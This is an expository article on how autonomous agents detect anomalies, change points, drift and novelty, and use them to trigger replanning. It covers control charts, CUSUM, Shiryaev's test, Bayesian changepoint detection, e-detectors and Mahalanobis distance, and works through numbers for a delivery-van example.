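# Anomaly and change detection as a trigger for revising plans and causal assumptions in autonomous agents

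## Plans, expectations and the ways they fail

An autonomous agent is a system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal, without a person approving each step. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving vehicles, factory controllers and language-model programs that operate other software. Each acts on a model of the world, which may be a set of equations, a table of past results or what a neural network learned in training. The agent uses this model to form expectations about what it will observe next, given the situation and its own action. Eventually the world changes and the expectations turn out wrong. The agent then has to notice, work out which of its beliefs has failed, and respond.

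An agent's *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation it may meet. A thermostat's policy, for example, is to turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A *plan* is a sequence of actions chosen in advance to get from the present situation to a goal. An agent is in *routine control* when it follows a policy or an existing plan without deliberating again, which is fast, takes little computation and is usually good enough.

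Plans are fragile because each step relies on the results of earlier steps and on unstated assumptions. The plan "load the parcels, drive to the shop, unload" assumes that the road is open, that the shop has not moved and that the clock is right. Some of a plan's assumptions are *causal assumptions*, beliefs about what will happen if the agent, or someone else, acts on some part of the system, such as the belief that taking the ring road gets the van there sooner. A plan has endless assumptions, so an agent can check only some of them. In the approach described in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), designers include the effects that matter most in the definition of each action, and the agent compares those effects with the state of the environment after it acts.

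### A van that takes 18 minutes

Suppose a self-driving delivery van runs a 12 km route between a depot and a shop. Past trips took 18 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around an average) of 6 minutes. If the times follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, about two in three trips take between 12 and 24 minutes. The van's expected time for its next trip is therefore 18 minutes, and the *residual* is the observed time minus the expected time. A 30-minute trip has a residual of +12 minutes, or +2 standard deviations. The van plans to leave 30 minutes before the shop's delivery bay closes, which allows for most of the ordinary variation.

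One day the trip takes 45 minutes because a burst water main has closed a lane, and the next day's trips are back near 18. The long trip was an *anomaly*, an observation that departs from expectation by more than normal variation explains. If trips average 24 minutes from a certain Monday on, that Monday is a *change point*, the moment after which the process producing the observations follows a different rule. Each trip may still look normal, because about one in six already took 24 minutes or more before the change. *Drift* is a gradual change, such as trips lengthening to the same 24-minute average by half a minute a month over a year, as new housing fills up along the road. *Novelty* is a kind of situation that the van's model or past experience does not cover, such as the first flood or the first delivery to a shop reachable only by ferry.

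These distinctions affect how the van should use its records. After the burst main, it should keep them all but give the 45-minute trip little weight. After a change point, trips from before that Monday are misleading. Under drift, old trips gradually become less useful, and in a flood the van has no relevant trips to consult.

The rise in the van's average recorded trip time from 18 to 24 minutes could have several causes. Travel time depends on traffic, among other things, and the rule that produces a variable from its direct causes is its *mechanism*. Heavier traffic changes an input but not the mechanism, so a model that takes traffic counts as an input will predict the longer trips correctly once it receives the new counts. A lower speed limit changes the mechanism. If the van's average speed drops from 40 to 30 km/h, the 12 km trip takes 24 minutes with no more traffic than before,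 but the old model will still predict 18. It is also possible that nothing on the road has changed and a faulty clock is logging each arrival 6 minutes late.

All three causes produce the same +6 minutes in the log, but they need different remedies. Heavier traffic may justify leaving at a quieter time, a lower limit may justify another route, and a faulty clock justifies a repair but no change of route. To tell the causes apart, the van needs other evidence, such as traffic counts, trips at three in the morning when the road is empty, or the times on the shop's receipts. Causal models make this reasoning systematic by recording which variables depend directly on which others.

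### From prediction to response

The work of catching a failed expectation divides into five steps, and each depends on what it receives from the one before.

| Step | What it passes on | In the van's case |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | An expected observation and its normal spread | 18 minutes, with a standard deviation of 6 |
| Compare | The residual | +6 minutes, or +1 standard deviation, on a typical trip |
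| Detect | An alarm, ideally with an estimate of when the change began | Trips have run long since about Monday |
| Diagnose | The assumption, component or mechanism that best explains the alarm | The speed limit fell; the clock and the traffic look normal |
| Respond | An action, and a corrected model for the next prediction | Leave earlier today, then compare routes at the new speeds |

A mistake early in the chain causes errors in later steps. If the model estimates the standard deviation as 2 minutes instead of 6, a routine 24-minute trip looks three standard deviations from the mean, and the detector will raise false alarms all week. If the alarm has no date, the agent can't use the best clue for diagnosis, which is what else happened that Monday.

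In the last step, the agent chooses a response. A *fallback* is a simple action, prepared in advance, that keeps the system safe while the cause is unknown. The van, for example, might pull over. *Re-planning* builds a new course of action from a revised model of the situation. In a *handover*, the agent passes the decision or the controls to a person. The steps do not always happen in the table's order, because diagnosis takes time and an agent in danger may have to fall back first.

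*EMPIRIC* (2026), a robot-planning system, already follows roughly this chain. For each skill in a plan, the agent states the outcome it expects, then checks that statement after the skill has run. If the agent believes the outcome is more likely false than true, it stops the sequence. For example, if it expects two glued blocks to rise together and sees them separate, it has evidence against its model of the glue. It may then revise the plan, gather more information, update its estimates or edit the program that simulates the world. Experiments use steps from the same budget as the task, so investigating a failure leaves fewer steps for the task itself.

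Besides checks after an action, the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) covers checks before it, which choose among candidates, and checks during it, which signal whether to stop or adjust. An agent driving a van that checks the time only on arrival will detect a delay too late to do anything about the parcels already on board.

### Early history

Walter Shewhart of the Bell telephone company drew the first control chart in a memo of 16 May 1924, according to Quality Digest (2024). In the memo, reproduced in Hunter's *The First Control Chart*, he proposed an inspection report that would show whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant. He set out the fuller theory in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (Shewhart, 1931), where he begins by asking the reader to write the letter *a* over and over. The letters never come out identical, however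 hard one tries, but they vary within a range that is recognisably the writer's own. Shewhart therefore defines control as prediction within limits, which means that past experience lets us say, at least approximately, how likely future observations are to fall within a given range.

He attributes variation inside the limits to *chance causes*, which are many and unknown and which the manufacturer should leave alone. A point outside the limits suggests an *assignable cause*, which the manufacturer can find and remove. His first worked case shows why the limits have to depend on the data. Two types of telephone apparatus each had a month in which about 3.0% of the inspected items were defective, against yearly averages near 1%. This indicated trouble for the first type but not the second, because inspectors had examined about 480 items a month of the first type and only about 150 of the second,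 and small samples fluctuate more. With limits three standard deviations from the average, the rule he uses later in the book, the upper limit is about 2.5% for the first type and 3.3% for the second.

Shewhart acknowledges that statistical theory alone cannot justify such limits and that the proof has to come from practice. He reports a study of about thirty items in mass production, in which engineers traced and removed the causes behind months that fell outside the limits. The average share of defectives fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. This is evidence that points outside the limits have findable causes but, as he concedes, it does not show that points inside have none. For that he turns to a test of insulating material in which several averages fell outside the limits. After researchers found and removed the causes, the next series stayed inside, and considerable further work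 found no other causes. He also estimates that the method gives about three false signals in 1,000 with plentiful data and perhaps five in 100 with very little.

Unlike a factory, which can remove an assignable cause, the van cannot change a speed limit, so it has to revise its model and its plan. The first detailed account of how a machine might supervise its own plan came from robotics. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute that pushed boxes around seven rooms. A program called STRIPS made the plans. It described each action by its preconditions, the facts the action makes true and the facts it makes false, so every plan also specified the results to expect. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had introduced a second program, PLANEX, which supervised execution.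 At every step, PLANEX had to establish whether the plan so far had produced the expected results, which part of the plan would now finish the task, and whether the robot could carry out that part under current conditions.

Replanning after every action would have avoided most of these questions, but Fikes and colleagues rejected it as too slow, because STRIPS took between 3 and 14 minutes to prepare plans of four to seven steps. Instead, for each point in the plan, their program PLANEX stored a *kernel*, the set of facts that would allow the remaining steps to succeed. After each action, it searched the kernels backwards from the goal and resumed the plan at the first one that was true. It could therefore skip steps that a lucky accident had made unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. It called for a new plan only when no kernel was true.

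In one experiment, the robot entered a second room on its way to a third and found a box blocking the door between them. The plan represented rooms and doors as variables, so PLANEX assigned them different values and sent the robot through a fourth room instead. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) still uses much the same kernel test. The method works backwards from the goal to find the condition under which each remainder of the plan would succeed. The agent continues if the current state meets any of these conditions and replans if it meets none.

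PLANEX could update its estimate of where the robot stood in the plan, but not its model of what actions do. Fikes and colleagues recognized this limitation and suggested that when an action consistently fails to produce an effect the model predicts, the system might delete the effect from the model, narrow the conditions under which it expects the effect, or repair the action itself. They offered no algorithm for choosing among these options.

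### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

PLANEX also had no counterpart to the control chart's limits. It compared facts with facts and could not allow for noisy observations. *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (Yu and Dayan, 2005), a paper on the brain, gives the clearest statement of the distinction an agent needs here. *Expected uncertainty* comes from the known unreliability of predictions in a familiar environment. *Unexpected uncertainty* comes from a gross change in the environment, which produces observations that strongly violate expectations. Someone who follows a weather forecast knows it is sometimes wrong and has no reason to stop listening after an ordinary error, but a marked drop in its reliability is a reason to look for another source.

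Yu and Dayan develop the idea using a laboratory task. A person sees several coloured arrows and then a light on the left or the right. One colour usually predicts the side, and the others are irrelevant. The experimenter can change which colour is predictive, and how reliable it is, without warning. After a wrong prediction, the person has to decide whether this was one of the cue's occasional errors or the predictive colour has changed.

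Let *m* be the cue's estimated miss rate, which is the expected uncertainty, and let *D* be the person's doubt that this colour is still the right one, which is the unexpected uncertainty. If the colour has changed, the old cue is irrelevant and points the wrong way half the time, so this explanation has weight 0.5 × *D*. If the colour has not changed, the miss was chance, and that explanation has weight *m* × (1 − *D*). The person should conclude that the colour has changed when the first weight exceeds the second, which rearranges to

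*D* > *m* / (0.5 + *m*).

An agent should require more evidence of change when its environment is normally noisier. If a cue normally misses 1% of the time, one more miss is enough to conclude that something has changed, provided the agent already puts the probability of change above 2%. That threshold rises to 23% for a cue that misses 15% of the time, and to 38% for one that misses 30% of the time.

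In the paper, *m* corresponds to the level of the signalling chemical acetylcholine, and *D* to that of norepinephrine. In simulations with the doubt signal at half strength, the model detected one colour switch late and missed the next. Its estimated miss rate gradually rose instead, so it came to treat a changed world as a noisy one. With the miss-rate signal at half strength, it detected changes far too often, a condition Yu and Dayan call "hyperdistractibility". Weakening both signals did less harm than weakening either alone, which suggests that the balance between them matters more than their absolute levels. The decision rule does not depend on whether brains really work this way, and the paper's support for that idea comes largely from earlier drug and lesion experiments, many of them in animals.

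The argument for re-planning only on unexpected uncertainty is that a plan already allows for the expected kind. The van's plan allows 30 minutes for an 18-minute trip because its model includes the 6-minute spread. If the van planned again after a 27-minute trip, it would use the same model and should arrive at the same plan. Worse, it might treat a chance delay as evidence against its route and switch to a road that is no better. A run of long trips that the spread cannot explain is a reason to re-plan, because the model behind the plan now looks wrong. Known kinds of mishap can still upset a plan, but slack in the timetable or a second attempt at a failed step can usually deal with them with less effort than re-planning.

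Expected and unexpected uncertainty are less distinct than their names suggest. Yu and Dayan point out that a richer model can turn unexpected uncertainty into expected uncertainty. For example, a van that has encountered twenty changes of speed limit can estimate how often they happen. But at any given moment, the model accounts for some surprises less well than others, and the agent has to decide which to act on.

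The central difficulty is deciding which surprises justify replanning, because an agent that reacts to all of them never finishes its task, while ignoring them all leaves it following a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. Robots that interpret camera images with vision-language models are especially prone to replanning too often, because the model's reading of a scene can change drastically from one image to the next. Checking the expected state against the observed one "can lead to constant replanning", according to *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026). The system in that paper instead maintains probabilities over the possible states. It replans when the plan's chance of success falls below a threshold, when an action looks unsafe, or when the plan has run out without reaching the goal.

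Choosing an alarm limit for the van involves a trade-off between the *false-alarm rate*, which is how often a detector signals when nothing relevant has changed, and the *detection delay*, which is the time between a change and the alarm it raises. Suppose the van raises an alarm whenever a single trip exceeds 24 minutes. If trip times are normally distributed, it will raise a false alarm about once in every six trips, but it will detect a real shift to a 24-minute average within about two trips. If the limit is 36 minutes, three standard deviations above the mean, false alarms fall to about one in 740 trips, but the same shift goes undetected for 44 trips on average. Every limit on single trips has this trade-off, which is why detectors such as the cumulative sum add up small residuals over many trips.

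## Detecting a lasting change in prediction errors

A 36-minute limit on single trips is slow to catch a lasting shift from 18 to 24 minutes, because the van checks each trip separately. After nine trips at the new average, the chance that at least one has exceeded 36 minutes is only 19%. The average of the nine trips is much stronger evidence. Its standard deviation is 2 minutes, a third of a single trip's, so an average of 24 is three standard deviations above the expected 18. However, the time of the change is unknown, so it is unclear which nine trips to average.

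*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) simulates ten samples of five readings from a stable process, then ten more after the process average has risen by a fifth of a standard deviation. None of the 20 sample averages crosses a three-standard-deviation limit, but a cumulative sum of the same data raises an alarm at the third sample after the shift.

### The cumulative sum

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, in 1954. It rests on a comparison of two explanations for each residual. Let *r* be a trip's residual in standard deviations. If nothing has changed, *r* follows a normal distribution with average 0, and its probability density is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2). If the average has risen by *δ* standard deviations, the density is proportional to exp(−(*r* − *δ*)²/2). The second divided by the first is the *likelihood ratio*, *L*, which measures how much better a change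 explains this residual than no change does. Its logarithm simplifies to

log *L* = *δr* − *δ*²/2 = *δ*(*r* − *δ*/2).

The log-likelihood ratios of independent residuals add, so the evidence for a change that began on a given day is proportional to the sum of *r* − *k* over all trips since that day, where *k* = *δ*/2. For a shift of one standard deviation, *k* is 0.5 standard deviations, or 3 minutes. A trip adds to the evidence if it takes longer than 21 minutes, which is halfway between the old and new averages, and reduces it if it is shorter.

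Since the van does not know the starting day, it uses whichever day gives the largest sum. It does not have to try every day again after each trip. If the best sum so far is positive, today's best sum continues it, and if it has fallen below zero, a fresh start does better. This gives the recursion

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *r*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0,

and the van raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a threshold *h*.

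*Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives the method from Wald's sequential test, which after each observation accepts "no change", rejects it or continues sampling. A monitor has to keep checking for changes, so the CUSUM restarts at zero where Wald's test would accept "no change". Without the restart, a month of light holiday traffic might take the sum down to −10. A real slowdown that added half a unit per trip would then need 20 trips just to bring the sum back to zero.

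Suppose the van uses *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, and its next nine trips go as follows.

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 19.8 | 14.4 | 26.4 | 23.4 | 28.2 | 25.2 | 22.8 | 29.4 | 24.6 |
| Residual *r* | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| *r* − *k* | −0.2 | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

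The alarm comes at the ninth trip, although no residual reached 2. Because *δ* is 1 here, the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. A value of 5.5 means the last seven trips are about 245 times as likely under a 24-minute average as under an 18-minute one. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the van used the same data to choose the starting day.

The sum also gives an estimate of when the change began. It was last at zero after trip 2, so the best estimate is trip 3. The seven trips from then on average 25.7 minutes, which is an estimate of the new trip time. Both estimates can be inaccurate. In a worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, the average of a process rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth observation, and the CUSUM raises an alarm at the twelfth. The sum was last at zero after the first observation, so the method dates the change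 six observations too early. The estimated new average, 55.2, is too low because it includes readings from before the change. An agent looking for the cause should therefore search a period around the estimated date.

An alarm also doesn't prove that the average has moved. Bourazas calculates that a CUSUM with a false alarm every 200 observations will signal after about 15 if the standard deviation doubles and the average doesn't change. A sum designed to detect increases is also almost insensitive to decreases, so an agent that needs to detect both has to run two sums, one for each direction.

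The same derivation works for data that are not normally distributed, but the formula for scoring each observation changes. Suppose a robot arm usually drops 2% of the objects it picks up, and its designers want to know if the rate rises to 6%. The likelihood ratio leads to a sum that rises by 0.96 after each drop and falls by 0.04 after each success.

### The price of speed

A detector's *average run length* is the average number of observations it takes to raise an alarm. If nothing has changed, this is the mean time to a false alarm, and after a change it is the average detection delay. The table below compares a three-standard-deviation limit on single trips with two CUSUMs, both using *k* = 0.5. The software company SAS publishes the CUSUM figures, and the single-trip figures follow from the normal distribution. All three raise alarms only for longer trips.

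| Shift in standard deviations | New average trip | Single-trip limit | CUSUM, *h* = 4 | CUSUM, *h* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 min | 741 | 335 | 931 |
| 0.25 | 19.5 min | 336 | 77 | 142 |
| 0.5 | 21 min | 161 | 27 | 38 |
| 1 | 24 min | 44 | 8.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 30 min | 6.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 36 min | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

With *h* = 5, the CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-trip limit and detects a one-standard-deviation shift four times as fast. The single-trip limit does better only when the shift is very large because, as Bourazas explains, it is a CUSUM with *k* = 3 and *h* = 0, the best setting for a shift of six standard deviations. For the van, a shift that large would mean trips of 54 minutes. Bourazas and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* both describe running the two detectors side by side. This takes little extra work and covers both small and large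 shifts, but it produces the false alarms of both detectors.

The designer can tune *k* to the size of shift that matters. According to Bourazas, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no detector with the same mean time to a false alarm catches a shift of size *δ* faster than a CUSUM with *k* = *δ*/2. A detector tuned to one size is slower to catch other sizes than a detector tuned to them. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* = 8, false alarms come every 737 trips on average. The van would catch a quarter-standard-deviation shift in 84 trips instead of 142, but would take 5.2 trips instead of 4.0 to catch a shift of two standard deviations.

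An agent that has just corrected its model has reason to be more suspicious than usual, because the correction may be wrong. Lucas and Crosier proposed starting the sum at *h*/2 in such cases. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that this cuts the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.4 to 6.35 observations when the shift is present from the start. The mean time to a false alarm in a two-sided CUSUM falls only from 465 to 430.

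How much faster could any detector be? Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, state the classical answer. When false alarms are very rare, the least achievable delay is approximately

log(mean time to a false alarm) / *I*,

and the CUSUM achieves it. The delay here is the average for whichever change date is worst for the detector. *I* is the *Kullback–Leibler information*, the average amount by which one observation made after the change raises the log-likelihood ratio in favour of a change. It is large when the new behaviour is easy to distinguish from the old and zero when the two look the same. For a normal average that shifts by *δ* standard deviations, *I* is *δ*²/2, so the van gains 0.5 per trip from a shift of one standard deviation and only a quarter as much from a shift half that size.

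With a false alarm every 931 trips, the formula gives a delay of 13.7 trips, but the published figure is 10.4. The formula omits a fixed correction, which matters less as false alarms become rarer. It is more accurate about how much the delay grows when false alarms are made rarer. Raising *h* from 4 to 5 makes them 2.8 times rarer, so the formula predicts an increase of log(2.8)/0.5, or about two trips. In the table, the delay rises from 8.4 to 10.4.

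Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only between four and five trips to the van's delay, whether they start out at one in a hundred trips or one in a million. In *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023) prove a similar lower limit for observations that fall into a fixed set of categories. They constrain the probability of any false alarm before the change, and the logarithm of one over that probability replaces the logarithm above.

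The other way to reduce the delay is to increase the information in each observation. If the van's model took traffic counts into account and the standard deviation of its residuals fell from 6 minutes to 3, a 6-minute shift would be two standard deviations instead of one, and each trip would be four times as informative. *I* also depends on the agent's policy, as Banerjee and colleagues emphasise. For example, a van that has stopped using the ring road collects no data about a new speed limit there.

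All these figures assume that residuals are independent, but real prediction errors often come in runs. For example, roadworks that delay the van today will probably delay it tomorrow. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations gives one every 38 if half of each deviation carries over to the next observation. If each deviation tends to be followed by one half as large in the opposite direction, false alarms come every 743 observations, and the detector is too insensitive. The usual remedy is to model the dependence and run the CUSUM on the improved model's residuals.

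### How probable is a change?

A CUSUM's threshold controls how often it gives false alarms, but the sum does not tell the agent how probable it is that something has changed. Shiryaev's test does, provided the agent can estimate in advance how often changes occur. Let *ρ* be the probability that a change happens at the next trip if none has happened yet. The van keeps the odds *O* that a change has already happened and updates them after each trip:

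*O*ₜ = *L*ₜ × (*O*ₜ₋₁ + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*).

Adding *ρ* to the odds and dividing by 1 − *ρ* accounts for a possible change since the last trip. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio *L* then accounts for the new residual. If a 5% probability that an alarm is false is acceptable, the van raises the alarm when the odds pass 19 to 1, a 95% probability of change.

If changes are expected once in 100 trips, the test puts the probability of a change at 4% after trip 3 in the table, 38% after trip 6 and 86% after trip 9. The CUSUM has raised its alarm by then, but a van with a 95% threshold has to wait for another trip or two like the last. If changes are expected only once in 1,000 trips, the probability after trip 9 is just 38%.

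Knowing *ρ* speeds up detection only slightly. In Banerjee and colleagues' formula for the delay of Shiryaev's test, the prior adds only |log(1 − *ρ*)| to the information gained per trip. When changes come once in 100 trips, the prior adds about 0.01, compared with 0.5 from the trip itself. The test is useful mainly because it gives the agent a probability that a change has occurred, which the agent can weigh against the drawbacks of acting. Both Shiryaev's test and the CUSUM require the agent to specify in advance what the process will look like after a change.

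Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, removed that requirement. Their method tracks the *run length*, the number of observations since the last change, and assigns a probability to each possible value. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with reaching the same calculation independently in 2007. After each observation, the agent does the following:

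1. For every possible run length, it calculates how probable the new observation was, given only the data from that run.
2. It multiplies the run length's probability by this figure.
3. It moves a fraction of the result to a run length of zero, to allow for a new change. The rest moves up by one, because the run has continued.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. It updates the average, and any other statistics it needs, for every run, and gives a new run its prior values.
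6. It forecasts the next observation by averaging the forecasts of all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

The fraction in step 3 is the *hazard*, which is constant at 1/*λ* if changes come at random once in *λ* observations on average.

Suppose the van gives 90% probability to a run of 20 trips averaging 18 minutes and 10% to a new run of two trips averaging 25. The next trip takes 27 minutes, which is about 2.4 times as likely under the short run as under the long one. With a hazard of 1%, the short run's probability rises to 21%, the long run's falls to 78%, and 1% goes to a run length of zero. The van raises its forecast for the following trip to about 20 minutes without raising an alarm. If more long trips follow, the old data will lose nearly all their influence on the forecast.

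The list of possible run lengths grows with each observation, and so does the computation needed to update it. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely run lengths once their total probability is below, say, one in 10,000, which keeps the average computation per observation steady. They tried the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, three years of daily Dow Jones returns, and the dates of fatal coal-mine explosions from 1851 to 1962. In the well data, the run length dropped to zero where the average visibly jumped. In these demonstrations, they compared the output with the data by eye and did not measure a false-alarm rate or detection delay.

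### Detecting a change without a model of it

The methods so far depend on a formula for the residuals, and if it is wrong, so are their false-alarm rates. Other sequential tests assume much less. An *e-detector* works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. On each trip, the van stakes one new imaginary unit along with everything it holds from earlier bets. The bets have to be fair or unfavourable: if nothing has changed, each unit staked must return at most one unit on average. If *E* is the return per unit, the van's total is

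*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁) × *E*ₜ.

As long as nothing has changed, the van's expected total is no more than the number of units it has put in. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 1,000, it must on average have put in at least 1,000 units by then. It puts in one unit per trip, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 trips. The argument does not require normally distributed errors or a known standard deviation.

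For the van, a suitable return is the trip time divided by 18. This averages at most 1 as long as the expected trip time, given the trips before it, is no more than 18 minutes. After the nine trips in the table, the total is 56. With the normal likelihood ratio as the return, the formula becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts test, a version of Shiryaev's test without the prior, which Banerjee and colleagues use in their simulations. On the same nine trips it reaches 598. To reach 1,000, the Shiryaev–Roberts test takes about one more trip at the 24-minute average, and the simple bet takes about 11. The simple bet is slower because it doesn't assume a distribution, though a better-chosen bet would narrow the gap.

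A *conformal test martingale* also bets, but on ranks. The van compares each new residual with all earlier ones and finds the fraction that are at least as large. The fourth-largest of 100 residuals gets a value of 0.04. If nothing has changed, these values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the residuals. After a slowdown, they cluster near 0. The van can bet on this with a return of 0.5/√*p*, where *p* is the value, so 0.04 multiplies its holdings by 2.5 and a value near 1 halves them. If it stakes a single unit at the start and nothing ever changes, the probability that its holdings ever reach 100 units is at most 1%.

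The test assumes that, without a change, the order of the observations carries no information. A van's trip times violate this assumption if traffic is heavy every morning and light every afternoon, so the van must first remove such patterns by using residuals from a model that includes the time of day. The test also becomes less sensitive as time passes after a change, because long trips accumulate in the record and each new one ranks as less unusual. If the test doesn't raise an alarm fairly soon after a change, it may never do so.

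### Gradual drift

The run lengths in the table assume a sudden shift. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), a software package for evaluating control charts, treats a drifting average as a separate case. A slow drift can take months to detect. Suppose the van makes 20 trips a month and its average time grows by half a minute a month. With *k* = 0.5, a trip adds to the CUSUM only if it takes over 3 minutes longer than expected, and the average trip takes six months to become that long. Until then, the sum tends to fall back to zero. Chance runs of long trips usually trigger the alarm a little sooner, typically after about five months, or 100 trips, according to a rough calculation from the published run lengths.

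Drift causes different problems for each method.

| Method | What the agent must know in advance | Effect of slow drift |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Normal behaviour and the size of shift to look for | The sum stays near zero until the drift approaches *k* |
| Shiryaev's test | The same, and how often changes occur | Early residuals fit "no change" better than the expected shift, so the probability stays low |
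| Adams and MacKay | The family of distributions, a prior for its parameters and how often changes occur | A steady slope has to appear as a staircase of separate runs |
| E-detector | A limit on normal behaviour, such as an average of at most 18 minutes | The total grows slowly at first |
| Conformal test martingale | That the order of normal observations carries no information | Recent trips join the comparison and hide part of the rise |

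*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out that the method assumes all observations between two changes come independently from the same distribution. The staircase arises because drifting data has no stretch where this holds.

An agent that keeps updating its expectations can miss drift altogether. If the van expects each trip to take as long as the average of its last 20, its estimate lags behind the true average by only about a quarter of a minute, or 0.04 standard deviations. No practical detector will find a shift that small. The van's predictions stay accurate, but its plan gets worse because it still leaves 30 minutes before the delivery bay closes. As the average trip grows from 18 to 24 minutes, its chance of arriving too late rises from 2% to 16%. The van should therefore also compare its trip times with a fixed reference, the trip time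 it assumed when it made the plan.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an agent divides its observations into windows and tests each one for a change. A relevant change occurs in one window out of 10,000. The test detects 95% of changes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the windows without one. In a million windows:

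- 100 contain a change, and the test detects 95 of them.
- 999,900 contain no change, and the test raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, fewer than one in 100. A test that caught every change would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

One way to reduce false alarms is to act only when two windows in a row raise an alarm. If false alarms are independent, this lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the detection rate to 90%, and nearly half of the remaining alarms are true. Requiring three in a row raises that share to 99%, but the agent misses 14% of changes and waits two windows longer than if it acted on the first alarm. These gains depend on false alarms being independent. If half of them carry over into the next window, as they might when a storm slows traffic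 all afternoon, fewer than 2% of the alarms that pass the two-window rule are true.

A CUSUM detects persistent changes by accumulating errors over successive trips. If the van's trip time changes once in 10,000 trips, a CUSUM with *h* = 5 will raise about 11 false alarms for every change, so about one alarm in 12 will be true. Raising *h* to about 9.7 would lengthen the time between false alarms to 100,000 trips and make about ten alarms in 11 true, but detecting a change would take 20 trips instead of 10. The delay only doubles because it grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. This relationship assumes that residuals are independent and normal even in the far tails, where the van has almost no data to check the assumption.

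A second test is useful when it draws on different evidence, so that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. For example, the times on the shop's receipts are a useful check on the van's clock, but a second program that reads the same clock would confirm every error. Suppose every alarm from the 1% test prompts the agent to consult another source, which confirms 90% of real changes and 2% of false alarms. About 86 true alarms and 200 false ones remain, so the share that are true rises from under 1% to 30%. The second test can be slow or expensive because it runs in only about one window in 100.

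The agent can also choose a first response whose cost is low enough to justify acting on an alarm that is probably false. If 0.94% of alarms are true, a response is worthwhile when the loss it prevents after a true alarm is more than about 106 times its cost. Leaving six minutes early tomorrow could meet that standard if a missed delivery is expensive, and the van can collect evidence from another trip before it considers changing its route.

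## Recognising a situation unlike any seen before

The CUSUM and Shiryaev's test compare two descriptions of the van's trips, a normal one and a slower one. When the van meets its first flood, it has no description of floods to compare with the normal one. E-detectors and conformal test martingales don't need such a description, but they build up evidence over many trips, and a van at the edge of deep water has to decide from a single observation. It has only a record of what is normal, and *novelty detection* measures how far a new observation lies from that record.

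*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach. An algorithm learns from normal examples only, then scores each new observation. If higher scores mean stranger observations, the agent raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

### Three ways to score strangeness

The simplest score measures how far each reading is from its average, but it misses unusual combinations of readings. Suppose the van also receives a traffic count, which averages 400 vehicles an hour with a standard deviation of 100. Trips take longer in heavy traffic, so the count and the trip time have a correlation of 0.8. One day a trip takes 27 minutes when the count is only 250. Each reading is 1.5 standard deviations from its average, and a gap at least that large occurs about one day in seven. However, such a long trip in such light traffic is very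 unusual.

The *Mahalanobis distance*, *D*, takes the correlation into account:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

Here *x* is the list of readings, *μ* is the list of their averages, and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. For two readings *a* and *b*, measured in standard deviations from their averages and with correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

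*D*² = (*a*² − 2*ρab* + *b*²) / (1 − *ρ*²).

For the long trip on the empty road, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −1.5, so *D*² is 8.1/0.36 = 22.5. The same trip with 550 vehicles an hour gives 2.5. If the readings follow a joint normal distribution, *D*² exceeds 2.5 on more than one trip in four and exceeds 22.5 on about one in 77,000.

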